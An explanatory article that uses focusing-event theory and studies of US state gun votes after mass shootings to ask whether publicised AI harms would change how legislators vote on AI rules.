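# Do publicised AI harms change how legislators vote on AI rules? Focusing-event theory and the evidence from gun votes

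## What focusing-event theory predicts and what votes can show

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and visibly harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same time. Earthquakes, oil spills and mass shootings are common examples. Political scientists use focusing-event theory to explain how such events push a problem onto the agenda, the set of problems and bills a legislature is actively considering. The theory is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because legislators have proposed new rules after publicised harms, including deaths linked to chatbots and fabricated sexual images of real people.

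Focusing-event theory does not imply that harms like these change legislators' minds. A problem can reach the agenda, and a bill about it can even become law, without any legislator changing their opinion. The most direct test so far, on gun votes in US state legislatures after mass shootings, found no average shift in votes. How that result fits with the theory depends on what the theory claims and on how much a vote can reveal about the legislator who cast it.

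### Kingdon's policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon had interviewed people who worked on health care and transportation policy, and wanted to explain why government takes up some problems and leaves others alone. The resulting theory is now called the Multiple Streams Framework. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* as a way to explain policymaking when people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

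The three streams run largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which often exist before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream contains the party balance in government, interest groups' preferences, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. When a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political climate coincide, a "policy window" opens. Advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can then attach their proposal to the problem and push for its adoption, but they have to act quickly because the window soon closes.

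Focusing events belong to the problem stream. Statistics, such as a rising unemployment or crime rate, can also draw attention to a problem, but Kingdon thought they were often not enough on their own. They might need to be reinforced by a crisis or disaster, a policymaker's personal experience, or a symbol that catches on, as the CAT scanner did for the rising cost of medicine. He considered disasters the most forceful of these, able to "bowl over" whatever else was on the agenda.

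Kingdon also noticed that concentrated harm attracts more attention than scattered harm. Flying is safer than driving, yet aviation produces more focusing events because a plane crash kills many people in one place at once. Events that happen soon after one another also reinforce each other. All the mentions of aviation accidents in Kingdon's transportation interviews came in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago.

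Even so, Kingdon thought an event was not enough without what he called an accompaniment, such as a concern that people already feel or a similar recent event. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that attention to a problem can shift dramatically, but policy changes dramatically only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve the problem.

### Birkland's narrower definition

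Kingdon's definition was loose, and it was hard to test. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, tightened it. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the first comprehensive analysis of focusing events. Under Birkland's definition an event must meet several conditions:

- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that harm is possible in the future.
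- The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a particular place or community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

Birkland called anything that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event. The word "potential" matters because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract, and many disasters attract little. This unpredictability makes the theory better at explaining the past than at forecasting, a limitation that Birkland acknowledges.

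The narrower definition let Birkland measure the size of each event by deaths and property damage, estimate how many people it might reasonably affect, and look for growth in the agenda over roughly the next two years. He mainly found that different kinds of disaster produce different kinds of politics. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation, while the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results.

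*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a later conference paper by Birkland (2019), returns to that contrast. It points out that the Three Mile Island accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one, so supporters of nuclear power could present it as a success for the plant's layered safety systems. Oil companies' representatives tended to stay away from congressional hearings after the Exxon Valdez spill, but the nuclear industry's were much readier to appear and argue their case. Opinion on nuclear power had also hardened before the accident, and the shift from promoting the industry to regulating it was already about five years old. Someone who looked only at the accident and the industry's later decline would therefore overestimate how much the accident contributed to that decline.

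### Doubts about the original account

In the same 2019 paper, Birkland called the original theory "mechanistic" and "at best incomplete". Under that theory, an event brings causes into focus, and policymakers examine what went wrong, learn from it, and choose among a small number of remedies. Birkland now thinks that events often multiply the explanations instead, at least early on, and that every group with a favoured proposal tries to show that its proposal would have prevented the disaster.

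The attacks of September 11, 2001 are one of Birkland's examples. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act well before any commission had investigated the attacks, and the political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years. Changes to aviation security went far beyond passenger screening and cockpit doors, the two weaknesses the hijackers had exploited, and experts had already known about most of the other issues. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland criticises the changes to emergency management more sharply. Congress moved the federal disaster agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, although the response to the attacks in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well. In Birkland's view, the reorganisation left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

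After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and underfunded schools. Congress did not act on most of these explanations, because it cannot easily restrict entertainment and does not run schools. Birkland adds that the influence of the National Rifle Association, the main US gun-rights lobby, ruled out effective gun control. That left harsher punishment for school shooters and more money for school security. The law reflected what Congress could pass at least as much as what the shooting had revealed.

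Birkland also suggests that an event might make legislation harder to pass by making it plain which policy is at stake. Compromise needs some vagueness, and without it the defenders of the status quo may resist harder. They can often win by waiting, because attention fades, the drawbacks of each proposal become clearer, and the pressure to act eases. Events that happen often enough may also stop focusing anyone's attention, which is hard to reconcile with Kingdon's observation that events close together reinforce each other. Neither claim specifies how frequent events must be before people get used to them.

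Events of all kinds may now attract less attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) measures public interest in 18 hurricanes by the volume of Google searches over a one-year period. Six of the hurricanes came before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after it. Interest was significantly lower for those during and after the pandemic than for those before it. The proposed explanation is that an overload of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, has dulled people's response both to events and to the stories advocates tell about them.

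If that is right, some events that would once have started a push for legislation no longer will. But six storms per period is a small sample, and hurricanes differ widely in where they strike and how much they destroy. The study also measures searches by the public, which may not match how legislators respond to a disaster.

### The steps from an event to a law

The theory implies a chain of steps. After an event, the problem gains salience, which is the attention it receives from the public, the press and politicians. Advocacy groups mobilise and offer their remedies, and legislators introduce bills. Committees and chamber leaders allow one of those bills to reach a vote, and each legislator votes for or against it. The bill becomes law if it gets enough votes and the other chamber and the executive also agree.

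Most of the evidence concerns the steps up to the introduction of bills. Birkland suggests measuring an event's influence by bills introduced, witnesses called before Congress, news stories and social media activity. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) measures attention to infectious disease outbreaks from 1995 to 2020 by counting mentions in the *New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, the published account of what members say on the floor. A member can give a speech about a disaster, or even sponsor a bill, without changing how they vote.

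Researchers have long known that a problem can reach the government agenda without leading to a new policy. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) asks separately why only some problems reach government agendas and why some policies on the agenda are never adopted. School shootings, for example, capture attention but seldom lead to policy change, as DeLeo and colleagues note, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own definitions of the problem.

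The costs of a disaster can also keep increased attention from leading to policy. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a climate disaster makes the risk more salient, so cutting emissions looks more worthwhile. But the disaster also destroys output and forces the government to pay for rebuilding, which leaves less money for cutting emissions. This is a theoretical result about costly climate policy, and the budget effect would matter less for a bill that mainly restricts what private companies may do.

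A disaster can lead to a new law without changing how any legislator votes, so the claim that it changes votes is a separate one. Suppose 60 members of a 100-member chamber already support a bill that the leadership has never scheduled. A disaster makes the subject urgent, the leadership schedules the bill, and it passes by 60 to 40 without anyone changing position. If instead only 35 members support the bill and the disaster wins over ten opponents, the bill fails by 45 to 55. A researcher who counted only new laws would conclude that the disaster had no effect, even though ten members changed their votes.

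One part of the original theory comes close to predicting changes of mind. If policymakers learn from a disaster, some of them should revise their views. But Birkland later called this part incomplete, and DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law is not evidence of learning. Many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes. Unchanged votes would therefore not refute focusing-event theory, but they would count against the stronger belief that disasters persuade legislators.

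### How votes can change

To test that belief, researchers need to know how individual legislators voted. A roll-call vote records each legislator's choice by name, but many measures pass without one. *Tarnishing Opponents, Polarizing Congress* cites a finding by Joshua Clinton and John Lapinski that only 11.9% of the bills that became law received a recorded vote in the House of Representatives. Studies of roll calls therefore cover an unusual subset of bills.

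Researchers can use these votes to estimate a legislator's ideal point, a number that gives the legislator's position on a policy scale. They usually assume that legislators tend to vote for the outcome closer to their own position. A statistical program then searches for the positions of legislators and bills that best reproduce the recorded votes. The scale often runs from left to right across all issues, so a shift on one narrow subject may barely change a legislator's estimated position.

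Votes may become more favourable to regulation after a disaster because sitting legislators change position (conversion) or because different people hold the seats (replacement). Replacement can still result from the disaster, if voters were angry about it, but it takes an election. Historically, replacement has been more important in Congress, where changes in voting patterns from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1980s came almost entirely from new members. Sitting members have contributed more to the recent polarisation of the parties, and by simple calculations account for about half of it.

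The third possibility is that the legislators and their views stay the same but the bills differ. Party leaders have a large influence on this because they decide which bills reach the floor. Harbridge, in *Is Bipartisanship Dead?*, argues that leaders of the majority party in the House have pursued partisan bills even where the two parties agreed on underlying policy. The resulting votes make the parties look more divided than they are. *A House Divided?* (Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski, 2016) examined votes on civil rights between 1877 and 2011 and found that standard measures of disagreement were hard to reconcile with the history of civil rights. The measures took too little account of which policies members were voting on, and a civil rights bill in one decade may propose something quite different from one in another.

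A small example shows how much this matters. Take a scale of regulation from 0, for no rules at all, to 10, for very strict rules. The status quo, meaning the law as it stands, is at 2. Each legislator votes for whichever is nearer, the bill or the status quo, and so the dividing line lies halfway between them. For any bill stricter than the status quo, the rule is:

vote yes if ideal point > (status quo + bill) ÷ 2

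Suppose the status quo is at 2 and a bill is at 4, so the dividing line is at 3. A legislator with an ideal point of 3.5 votes yes. A disaster then persuades this legislator to favour stricter rules, and the ideal point rises to 4. But the disaster also encourages the bill's sponsors to propose a much stricter bill, at 7, which moves the dividing line to 4.5. The legislator now votes no, because the new bill is 3 points away and the status quo is only 2 points away. Someone who saw only the two votes would think the legislator had turned against regulation.

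It is just as easy to make the opposite error and infer that a legislator's position has changed when it hasn't. Suppose a second legislator has an ideal point of 2.6 and votes no on the original bill at 4, because the bill is 1.4 points away and the status quo is only 0.6 away. After the disaster, the sponsors of a different measure propose a milder bill at 3. The dividing line falls to 2.5, so the legislator votes yes, even though their ideal point is still 2.6.

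| Legislator | Ideal point | Position of bill | Dividing line | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, before the disaster | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| First, after the disaster | 4 | 7 | 4.5 | No |
| Second, before the disaster | 2.6 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Second, after the disaster | 2.6 | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |

Even a researcher who knew each bill's exact position would learn only a little from these votes. The first legislator's yes vote shows that their ideal point was above 3 before the disaster, and the later no vote shows that it was below 4.5 afterwards. A legislator who stayed at 3.5 and one who moved from 4 to 3.5 would both have cast these two votes.

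Looking at the whole chamber does not necessarily help either. Suppose that the disaster moves every legislator up the scale by one point, and that the sponsors respond by replacing the bill at 4 with a bill at 6. The dividing line also rises by one point, from 3 to 4, so every member votes the same way as before. The tally is identical even though every member has become more favourable to regulation.

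Votes alone therefore do not reveal conversion. To find it, a researcher has to follow the same legislators over time and compare their votes on similarly strict bills, ideally the same bill reintroduced. The researcher also needs to compare them with legislators whom the event did not affect, in case everyone's votes were already moving in the same direction.

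## State legislators' votes after mass shootings in their districts

*Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2024) examines whether state legislators vote differently on gun bills after a mass shooting in their district. The first version covered six states. The latest, from March 2026, covers all 50 states and votes from 2011 to 2022. In both versions, the average effect is close to zero.

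Mass shootings are well suited to studying whether publicised harms change legislators' votes. They fit Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, and they happen in some districts and not others, so legislators from unaffected districts can serve as a comparison group. State legislatures also vote on gun bills often enough that most members have a voting record from both before and after a shooting.

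The researchers counted a shooting if the gunman murdered at least four other people with firearms in a single incident in a public place. They left out killings connected with other crimes, such as gang violence.

### A score for each legislator's position on guns

The study uses data from the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence. Its staff read 15,299 state gun bills and judged whether each would strengthen the state's gun laws, weaken them or leave them unchanged. For example, they coded a 2013 California bill as strengthening because it let relatives and police ask for an order to take guns temporarily from a dangerous person. They coded another California bill from that year as weakening because it loosened the rules for the state's list of approved handguns.

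Chen and Kappelman combined these codes with roll-call votes. A yes vote on a strengthening bill and a no vote on a weakening bill both counted as support for restrictions. They then compared legislators in pairs, using the Bradley-Terry model, a method that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches:

logit(p_ij) = λ_i − λ_j

Here λ_i and λ_j are the scores of legislators i and j, and p_ij is the probability that i comes out higher than j when the two are compared. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). If two legislators have the same score, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. The researchers estimated the scores that make the recorded votes most likely for 14,585 legislators. They call the result the Gun Issue Score, which is an ideal point for a single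 subject.

Pairwise scores show only where legislators stand relative to each other. If every score rises by one point, every difference λ_i − λ_j stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. The votes therefore cannot fix the position of the whole scale, so researchers have to anchor it to something else to compare years. In the six-state version, Chen and Kappelman used chamber leaders whose districts had no shootings, and assumed that these leaders' views on guns changed little from year to year. In the latest version, they anchor the scores within each state and year to general ideology scores, which place legislators on a left-right scale across all subjects.

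The direction of the scale also changed. Higher scores meant more support for restrictions in the 2024 version, but the latest version treats lower scores as more restrictive. Misreading the direction would reverse every result, but it can be checked against the National Rifle Association's grades. Chen and Kappelman converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 100 for an A+, and matched them to the scores of 5,095 legislators. The correlation was positive, at 0.58, so higher scores do go with friendliness to gun rights and lower scores with support for restrictions.

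The correlation is only moderate, but many legislators have no grade, and most grades stay the same from one election to the next. The legislators at the two ends of the scale are also plausible. In an article for ProMarket, Kappelman and Chen identify the most permissive as John Tobia, a Florida Republican. He was the only one of Florida's representatives to vote against a gun control measure that followed the Sandy Hook school shooting. The most restrictive was Daniel Hernandez, an Arizona Democrat who survived the 2011 shooting of Representative Gabby Giffords.

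### Comparing affected legislators with the rest

Votes on guns might have been changing even without a shooting, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose that the average score of affected legislators falls from 0.20 to 0.10 after a shooting, while the average for other legislators falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The changes are −0.10 and −0.05, and the difference between them, −0.05, is the estimated effect of the shooting.

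The method works even though the two groups started at different levels, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the shooting. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the shooting, but they can check whether the groups were moving in parallel before it.

Because the shootings happened in different years, pooling all the legislators would compare some of those affected in 2018 with those affected in 2013, whose votes may still be changing in response to the earlier shooting. Chen and Kappelman avoided this with a "stacked" design. They built a separate dataset for each shooting, containing the legislators it affected and others whose districts had no mass shooting during the study period. They then stacked these datasets and estimated one average effect, allowing for each legislator's usual position and for general changes from year to year.

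Legislators counted as affected only if they had votes from both before and after the shooting. This left 90 affected legislators and 53 shootings in 23 states. The main comparison includes 4,208 of the 14,585 legislators with scores.

### The average effect

In the first period after a shooting, the scores of affected legislators moved 0.024 towards looser gun laws relative to the others, with a standard error of 0.065. Chance could easily explain a change this small. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.105 to 0.152, with negative values meaning a shift towards restrictions. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely legislators differ, is 0.732, so an average shift towards restrictions of more than about one-seventh of a standard deviation is unlikely.

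Kappelman and Chen write, in less technical terms, that they can rule out any shift larger than about a fifth of the typical difference between legislators who favour gun rights and those who favour gun control. The upper end of the interval is about a fifth of the standard deviation, but the standard deviation measures the spread among all legislators, not the gap between the two groups.

The result also applies only to the average. If nine of the 90 affected legislators had each moved a full point towards restrictions and the other 81 had not moved, the average shift would be about −0.1, which is still inside the interval. The study makes a general change of mind unlikely, but a few legislators could still have changed their positions substantially, which could decide a close vote.

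Chen and Kappelman also looked for effects in narrower groups of legislators and shootings, and among legislators whose districts were near a shooting.

| Comparison | Estimated shift | Standard error | Affected legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, shooting in the district | 0.024 | 0.065 | 90 |
| Democrats | 0.061 | 0.078 | 48 |
| Republicans | −0.004 | 0.072 | 42 |
| Within 5 miles | 0.052 | 0.073 | 408 |
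| Within 25 miles | −0.060 | 0.049 | 1,164 |
| Within 50 miles | −0.048 | 0.039 | 1,524 |
| Within 100 miles | −0.057 | 0.050 | 1,812 |
| Nine or more killed | 0.102 | 0.136 | 28 |
| Fewer than nine killed | −0.010 | 0.075 | 62 |
| School shootings | 0.111 | 0.254 | 11 |
| Workplace shootings | 0.135 | 0.158 | 16 |
| Acts of terror | 0.027 | 0.082 | 11 |
| Hate-motivated shootings | −0.068 | 0.130 | 16 |

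None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. The results by party show no sign that shootings pushed Democrats towards restrictions and Republicans away from them, a split that would also have left the overall average near zero.

The results for types of shooting are much weaker evidence. Only 11 affected legislators represented districts with school shootings, and the confidence interval for them runs from about −0.39 to 0.61. This range is compatible with effects of more than half a standard deviation in either direction. Kappelman and Chen correctly report that none of the types produced measurable average effects, but the study could have detected an effect of school shootings only if it was very large.

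Among the smaller groups, Republicans affected by hate-motivated shootings stand out. They moved by −0.198 relative to other Republicans, with a standard error of 0.022. But there were only three of them, and the study includes so many comparisons that a few were likely to look significant by chance.

These estimates follow individual legislators, so they test for conversion. To test for replacement, the researchers repeated the analysis by district, comparing the scores of whoever held the seat before and after a shooting with those from districts that had no shooting. They again found no effect on average, so voters in the affected districts did not, on average, replace their legislators with people who voted differently on guns. This test would still miss replacement elsewhere, for example if a famous shooting helped supporters of gun control win seats across a state.

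### How the sample grew

The finding changed little as the study expanded. In the 2024 version, Chen and Kappelman began with California, where the average shift was −0.029 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard error of 0.062. They then added Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Missouri and Texas, mostly to cover both strict and loose gun laws. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen, Kappelman and Thompson, 2025), a short summary of that work, covers 264 legislators and 11 shootings in California, and 1,593 legislators and 17 shootings in the other five states.

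A second version kept the six states but introduced the stacked design. The third extended the study to all 50 states, replaced the anchor and reversed the scale. The 53 shootings overlap heavily with the original 28, so the three versions do not independently confirm one another, but they do show that the result does not depend on California or on one way of anchoring the scores. Chen and Kappelman also got the same result using a different statistical model to estimate ideal points.

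The estimates for individual shootings changed more. In the second version, the researchers reported statistically significant shifts after 17 of the 28 shootings, eight towards restrictions and nine away from them. They suggested that the race of the victims, the politics of the district or the amount of media coverage might explain the differences.

Most of those shifts rested on one or two legislators. After a 2013 shooting in Hialeah, Florida, the only affected legislator's score moved 1.109 away from gun control, more than half the length of the scale, with a reported standard error of just 0.072. A single legislator's score can swing widely depending on which bills come up that year, and a conventional standard error can badly understate this variation. Even the shift after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, which the researchers described as a large positive effect, was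 not statistically significant by the usual standard.

In the latest version, Chen and Kappelman therefore added a permutation test. For each shooting, they randomly picked as many legislators as the shooting had affected, treated them as the affected ones, and recalculated the effect. They repeated this 100 times. If the real estimate is no more extreme than most of the fake ones, ordinary variation in voting could explain it.

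Six of the 48 shootings in the test, or 12.5%, had estimates in the most extreme 5% of the fake results. Chance alone would produce two or three. The researchers call the 12.5% figure only marginally above the expected rate. That seems slightly too dismissive, since the probability of getting six or more by chance would be below 5% if the tests were independent. A few shootings may really have changed how the local legislator voted. But the test cannot show which of the six effects are real, and it could easily miss others because each shooting had only one to three affected legislators.

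The researchers also broke the results down by state and found large shifts in opposite directions. After shootings in their districts, Republicans became more permissive in Michigan and more restrictive in California, while Democrats became more restrictive in New York and more permissive in Minnesota. Chen and Kappelman suggest that some legislators reinforced their party's position, while others moved towards the dominant position in their state. Together, these explanations could account for almost any pattern, and most of the estimates again depend on very few people.

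### What legislators told the researchers

Before analysing the votes, Chen and Kappelman interviewed five current and former California legislators, four Democrats and one Republican, who had represented districts where mass shootings occurred. Most thought they had responded strongly, and said they had introduced or voted for bills they would not have supported without the shooting.

Some of the Democrats described something very close to Kingdon's policy window. One said that advocates who do not act after a tragedy lose the chance to hold public attention long enough to change anything. Another had introduced legislation in response to the local shooting. A third represented a fairly conservative community where some of the victims' families supported gun rights, and had tried to walk a "very fine line".

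The Republican said the party had warned that each tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat at the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not verify the threat, but they found that the legislator posted nothing about gun proposals for 181 days after the shooting. In the study, they describe the post that ended this silence as opposing a looser gun law, but in ProMarket they describe it as opposing a restriction.

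The researchers contrast these accounts with the unchanged voting records. Both can be true, because a Democrat who already voted for every restriction could respond to a shooting by writing a new one without changing their voting score. Chen and Kappelman also examined sponsorship. In the 2024 version, they found that affected legislators neither wrote nor cosponsored more gun bills than before. In the second version, affected Democrats in California were less active on guns than other Democrats in the year after a shooting, although the researchers warn that the two groups may already have been diverging.

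### Connecticut after Sandy Hook

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Chen and Kappelman estimate that the affected Connecticut Republicans then moved almost two standard deviations towards gun restrictions, relative to other Republicans in the state. This estimate (−1.408) is the largest from any of their models.

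This evidence appears to rest on one person, John McKinney, the Republican leader in the state Senate, who represented Newtown before and after the shooting. His Gun Issue Score was 0.398 in 2011, −0.972 in 2012 and −0.997 in 2013.

Almost all of this fall came before the mid-December 2012 shooting could have affected McKinney's votes. The score fell by 1.370 between 2011 and 2012, but by only 0.025 between 2012 and 2013. The estimate of −1.408 is close to the total fall since 2011, so the calculation seems to have used 2011 as the "before" year. Under the rule that Chen and Kappelman described in the second version, a shooting in the second half of a year counts from the following year. That would make 2012 the "before" year, and McKinney's score would hardly have changed.

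The finding would still fail if the scale were reversed, because the fall would still come too early. Reversing the scale would also make McKinney one of the more permissive legislators in 2013, which does not fit his record. According to *Newtown's GOP Senator Booed by Both Sides of Gun Debate* (2013), a Bloomberg News article, McKinney was one of five Republican senators who supported an assault-weapons ban in 2001. His grade from the National Rifle Association had since dropped from A+ to D-.

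Given this history, McKinney's 2011 score looks odd, since it places a long-standing supporter of an assault-weapons ban on the permissive side of the scale. The score may reflect the bills that came up in 2011 more than his views. He did tell Bloomberg that "Newtown changed me", and that he looked differently at some specific gun laws. After the shooting he co-wrote a bill to limit magazines to ten bullets, and was the only Republican named on it. The shooting may well have affected his views, but it didn't cause the change in his score.

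The law that Connecticut passed less than four months later is a better test. Both chambers of the Connecticut General Assembly approved *An Act Concerning Gun Violence Prevention and Children's Safety* on April 3, 2013, and the governor signed it the next day. The act added more than 100 types of weapon to the state's assault-weapons ban, banned the sale of magazines holding more than ten rounds, and required background checks for all gun sales.

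Three of the four Republicans who represented parts of Newtown voted for the law, according to WLAD's *Area lawmakers split on new gun violence prevention bill*. The three included McKinney and Mitch Bolinsky. Bolinsky, who represented most of the town in the House, described the vote as historic in the Connecticut House Republicans' *Rep. Bolinsky casts historic vote to enhance safety following Sandy Hook shooting* (2013). He had only joined the House in January 2013, so he had no earlier votes to compare.

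The third, DebraLee Hovey, is the clearest example of conversion. The Day's editorial *In the end, Newtown representative got it right* describes her earlier record. In 2004 she opposed a bill to report people barred from owning guns to the FBI, and in 2006 one to make it a crime not to report a lost or stolen gun. In 2011 she voted to let some people who had lost their gun rights because of mental or developmental disabilities reapply for permits. After the shooting she came out in favour of background checks and then voted for the whole law. She said she had had to look into the faces of the families and could not vote against the bill while representing that community.

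Hovey's conversion would not count in the study's main comparison because the school was outside her district, which included only a small part of Newtown. The town provided 1,613 of the district's 11,299 votes in the 2012 election, according to Connecticut Election History's *2012 Nov 6 :: General Election :: State Representative :: District 112*.

The fourth Republican, Dan Carter, voted no. Carter told the Daily Voice that the bill contained some good measures, including universal background checks and permits for long guns, and that he had introduced some of them himself. But he thought the package would not make anyone safer. His vote is therefore weak evidence of his position on background checks.

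Support for the law also went well beyond Newtown. The Senate passed it by 26 votes to 10, with six of the 14 Republicans in favour (UPI, 2013). In the House, 20 of the 51 Republicans present voted for it, according to a *New York Times* report preserved by News Sniffer. Excluding the four Newtown members, 23 of the 61 Republicans who voted across both chambers were in favour, or 38%. Nine of those 61 represented other districts in the Danbury area around Newtown, and five of the nine voted yes, according to WLAD's published tally.

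Support appears to have been strongest in Newtown and weaker further away, but the numbers are small, and Republicans in the area may already have been more moderate. Some of the 23 would presumably have voted for such a law before the shooting. Others may have changed their minds because of it, even though it happened outside their districts.

### What the comparison removes

That possibility points to the study's most important limit, which is that difference-in-differences subtracts any change that affected and unaffected legislators share. If Sandy Hook had moved every legislator in the country half a point towards restrictions, the estimated effect would be zero. Such a shift may also be lost earlier, when the scores are calculated. The pairwise votes show only relative positions, so if all the legislators in a state change their views on guns by the same amount, only the anchor can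 reveal the change. The anchor is a set of general ideology scores, which cover every subject and may barely move, in which case the shift disappears.

The earlier anchor had a similar weakness, because it relied on chamber leaders not changing, and a famous shooting might affect them as much as anyone else.

Chen and Kappelman therefore tested whether legislators changed their votes more after a shooting in or near their own district, not whether a nationally famous shooting changed votes everywhere. Counting legislators within 100 miles as affected helps a little, but a shooting televised nationwide affects legislators at any distance, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

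In May 2023, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, two Republican state representatives, Sam Harless and Justin Holland, voted in committee to raise the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles from 18 to 21. Harless called the vote the least that legislators could do for the families. The bill died soon afterwards. Chen and Kappelman open their paper with this story, but Uvalde is not one of the 53 shootings they study, and their voting data end in 2022. Even with later data, neither man would have counted as affected in the main comparison, because neither represented Uvalde. Both could have been in the comparison group, where their shift towards restrictions would have made any effect on the local legislators look smaller.

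The coding of the bills is a lesser concern. Giffords is an advocacy group with an interest in how people see gun legislation, but its staff only had to judge the direction of each bill, which is usually obvious. Chen and Kappelman checked the codes and concluded that "strengthen" generally meant more restrictive and "weaken" more permissive. The comparison with the National Rifle Association's grades is also reassuring, because the NRA has the opposite aims. A confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from publishing the full dataset, which makes the check harder for others to repeat.

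A bigger problem is that the codes record only a bill's direction, not how strict it is. A ban on assault weapons and a small change to licensing both count as strengthening, so if the bills become more or less strict, the coded votes may still not show that a legislator has changed their mind.

Ceiling effects also limit the study. A legislator who already votes for every gun-control measure cannot show a stronger conviction by voting because, as Chen and Kappelman point out, nobody can vote "extra yea". Many Democrats were probably in this position before a shooting, so the result for Democrats is weak evidence about whether shootings changed their convictions.

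The ceiling cannot explain the result for Republicans, who had plenty of room to vote for more restrictions. Kappelman and Chen attribute their lack of movement to party leaders, primary challenges and the gun lobby, which watches closely for deviation. This is plausible, and it fits the Republican legislator's account of the threat over tweets. But the researchers did not measure party pressure or compare legislators who faced more of it with those who faced less. Republicans who sincerely opposed gun control, and saw nothing in a local shooting to change their minds, would have voted the same way.

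## Gun laws after mass shootings: more bills, and results that follow the majority party

Mass shootings change which gun bills and laws state legislatures produce, even though Chen and Kappelman found no average change in how local legislators vote. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) found in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* that legislators introduce about 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Which laws pass depends on which party controls the legislature. Under Republican control, the number of new laws that loosen gun restrictions roughly doubles.

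### Bills introduced and laws passed

Luca and colleagues found 20,409 firearm bills across all 50 states from 1990 to 2014, and 3,199 of them became law. Their definition of a mass shooting resembled Chen and Kappelman's, but required that at least three of the dead be neither related to nor romantically involved with the killer. They used difference-in-differences to compare states that had a mass shooting in the previous year with states that did not.

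Because the outcome is a count, they used a Poisson regression, a model in which each factor multiplies the expected number of bills:

expected bills = exp(state + year + β × shooting + other factors)

The state term accounts for some states always having more gun bills than others, and the year term accounts for changes across the whole country. "Shooting" is 1 if the state had a mass shooting in the previous year and 0 otherwise, so a shooting multiplies the expected number of bills by exp(β). The researchers estimated β at 0.143, and exp(0.143) is about 1.15, which gives the 15% increase, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The estimate is not very precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%.

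Attention seems to matter, as Kingdon's theory implies. Each additional hour of gun-related coverage on the main networks' evening news in the ten days from the shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But deadlier shootings also get more coverage, so the researchers could not separate the effect of coverage from that of the deaths. Mass shootings caused only 0.13% of gun deaths in the period, yet the researchers estimated that it would take about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. That estimate is rough, but it fits Kingdon's observation about concentrated harm.

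To find out what the new laws did, Luca and colleagues hired eight people to read summaries of the laws. They did not tell the readers the state, the year or the purpose of the study. Two people read each summary, and the researchers counted only the laws that both classified as tightening restrictions or both classified as loosening them.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
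|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more (not significant) |
| Firearm laws passed | 32% more | 7% more (not significant) |
| Laws loosening restrictions | 115% more | No significant change |
| Laws tightening restrictions | No significant change | No significant change |

The 115% increase starts from a low base, since the average state passed only one clearly loosening law every four years. It is also uncertain, because the two readers disagreed about nearly half of all the laws, which were then excluded from the analysis. Under Democrats, the estimated effect on tightening laws was close to zero, but the data are compatible with anything from about a quarter fewer such laws to a third more. After shootings that killed ten or more people, legislatures under both parties passed more tightening laws, although this result is based on only 11 cases.

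All of these changes can happen without any legislator changing their mind. Republicans who already favoured looser gun laws could respond to a shooting by passing more of them. In May 2019, the year after the Parkland school shooting, Florida's legislature passed a bill to let more teachers carry guns, and one Republican supporter said it "allows the good guys to stop the bad". Poliquin wrote in 2022 that both parties use mass shootings as an opportunity to propose bills that fit their ideology.

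The two studies are therefore compatible. Chen and Kappelman give a Republican who votes for every permissive bill the same score whether the chamber votes on one such bill or three. Neither study can detect a response that all states have in common, which the year term in Luca and colleagues' model absorbs.

### Voters who decide on guns alone

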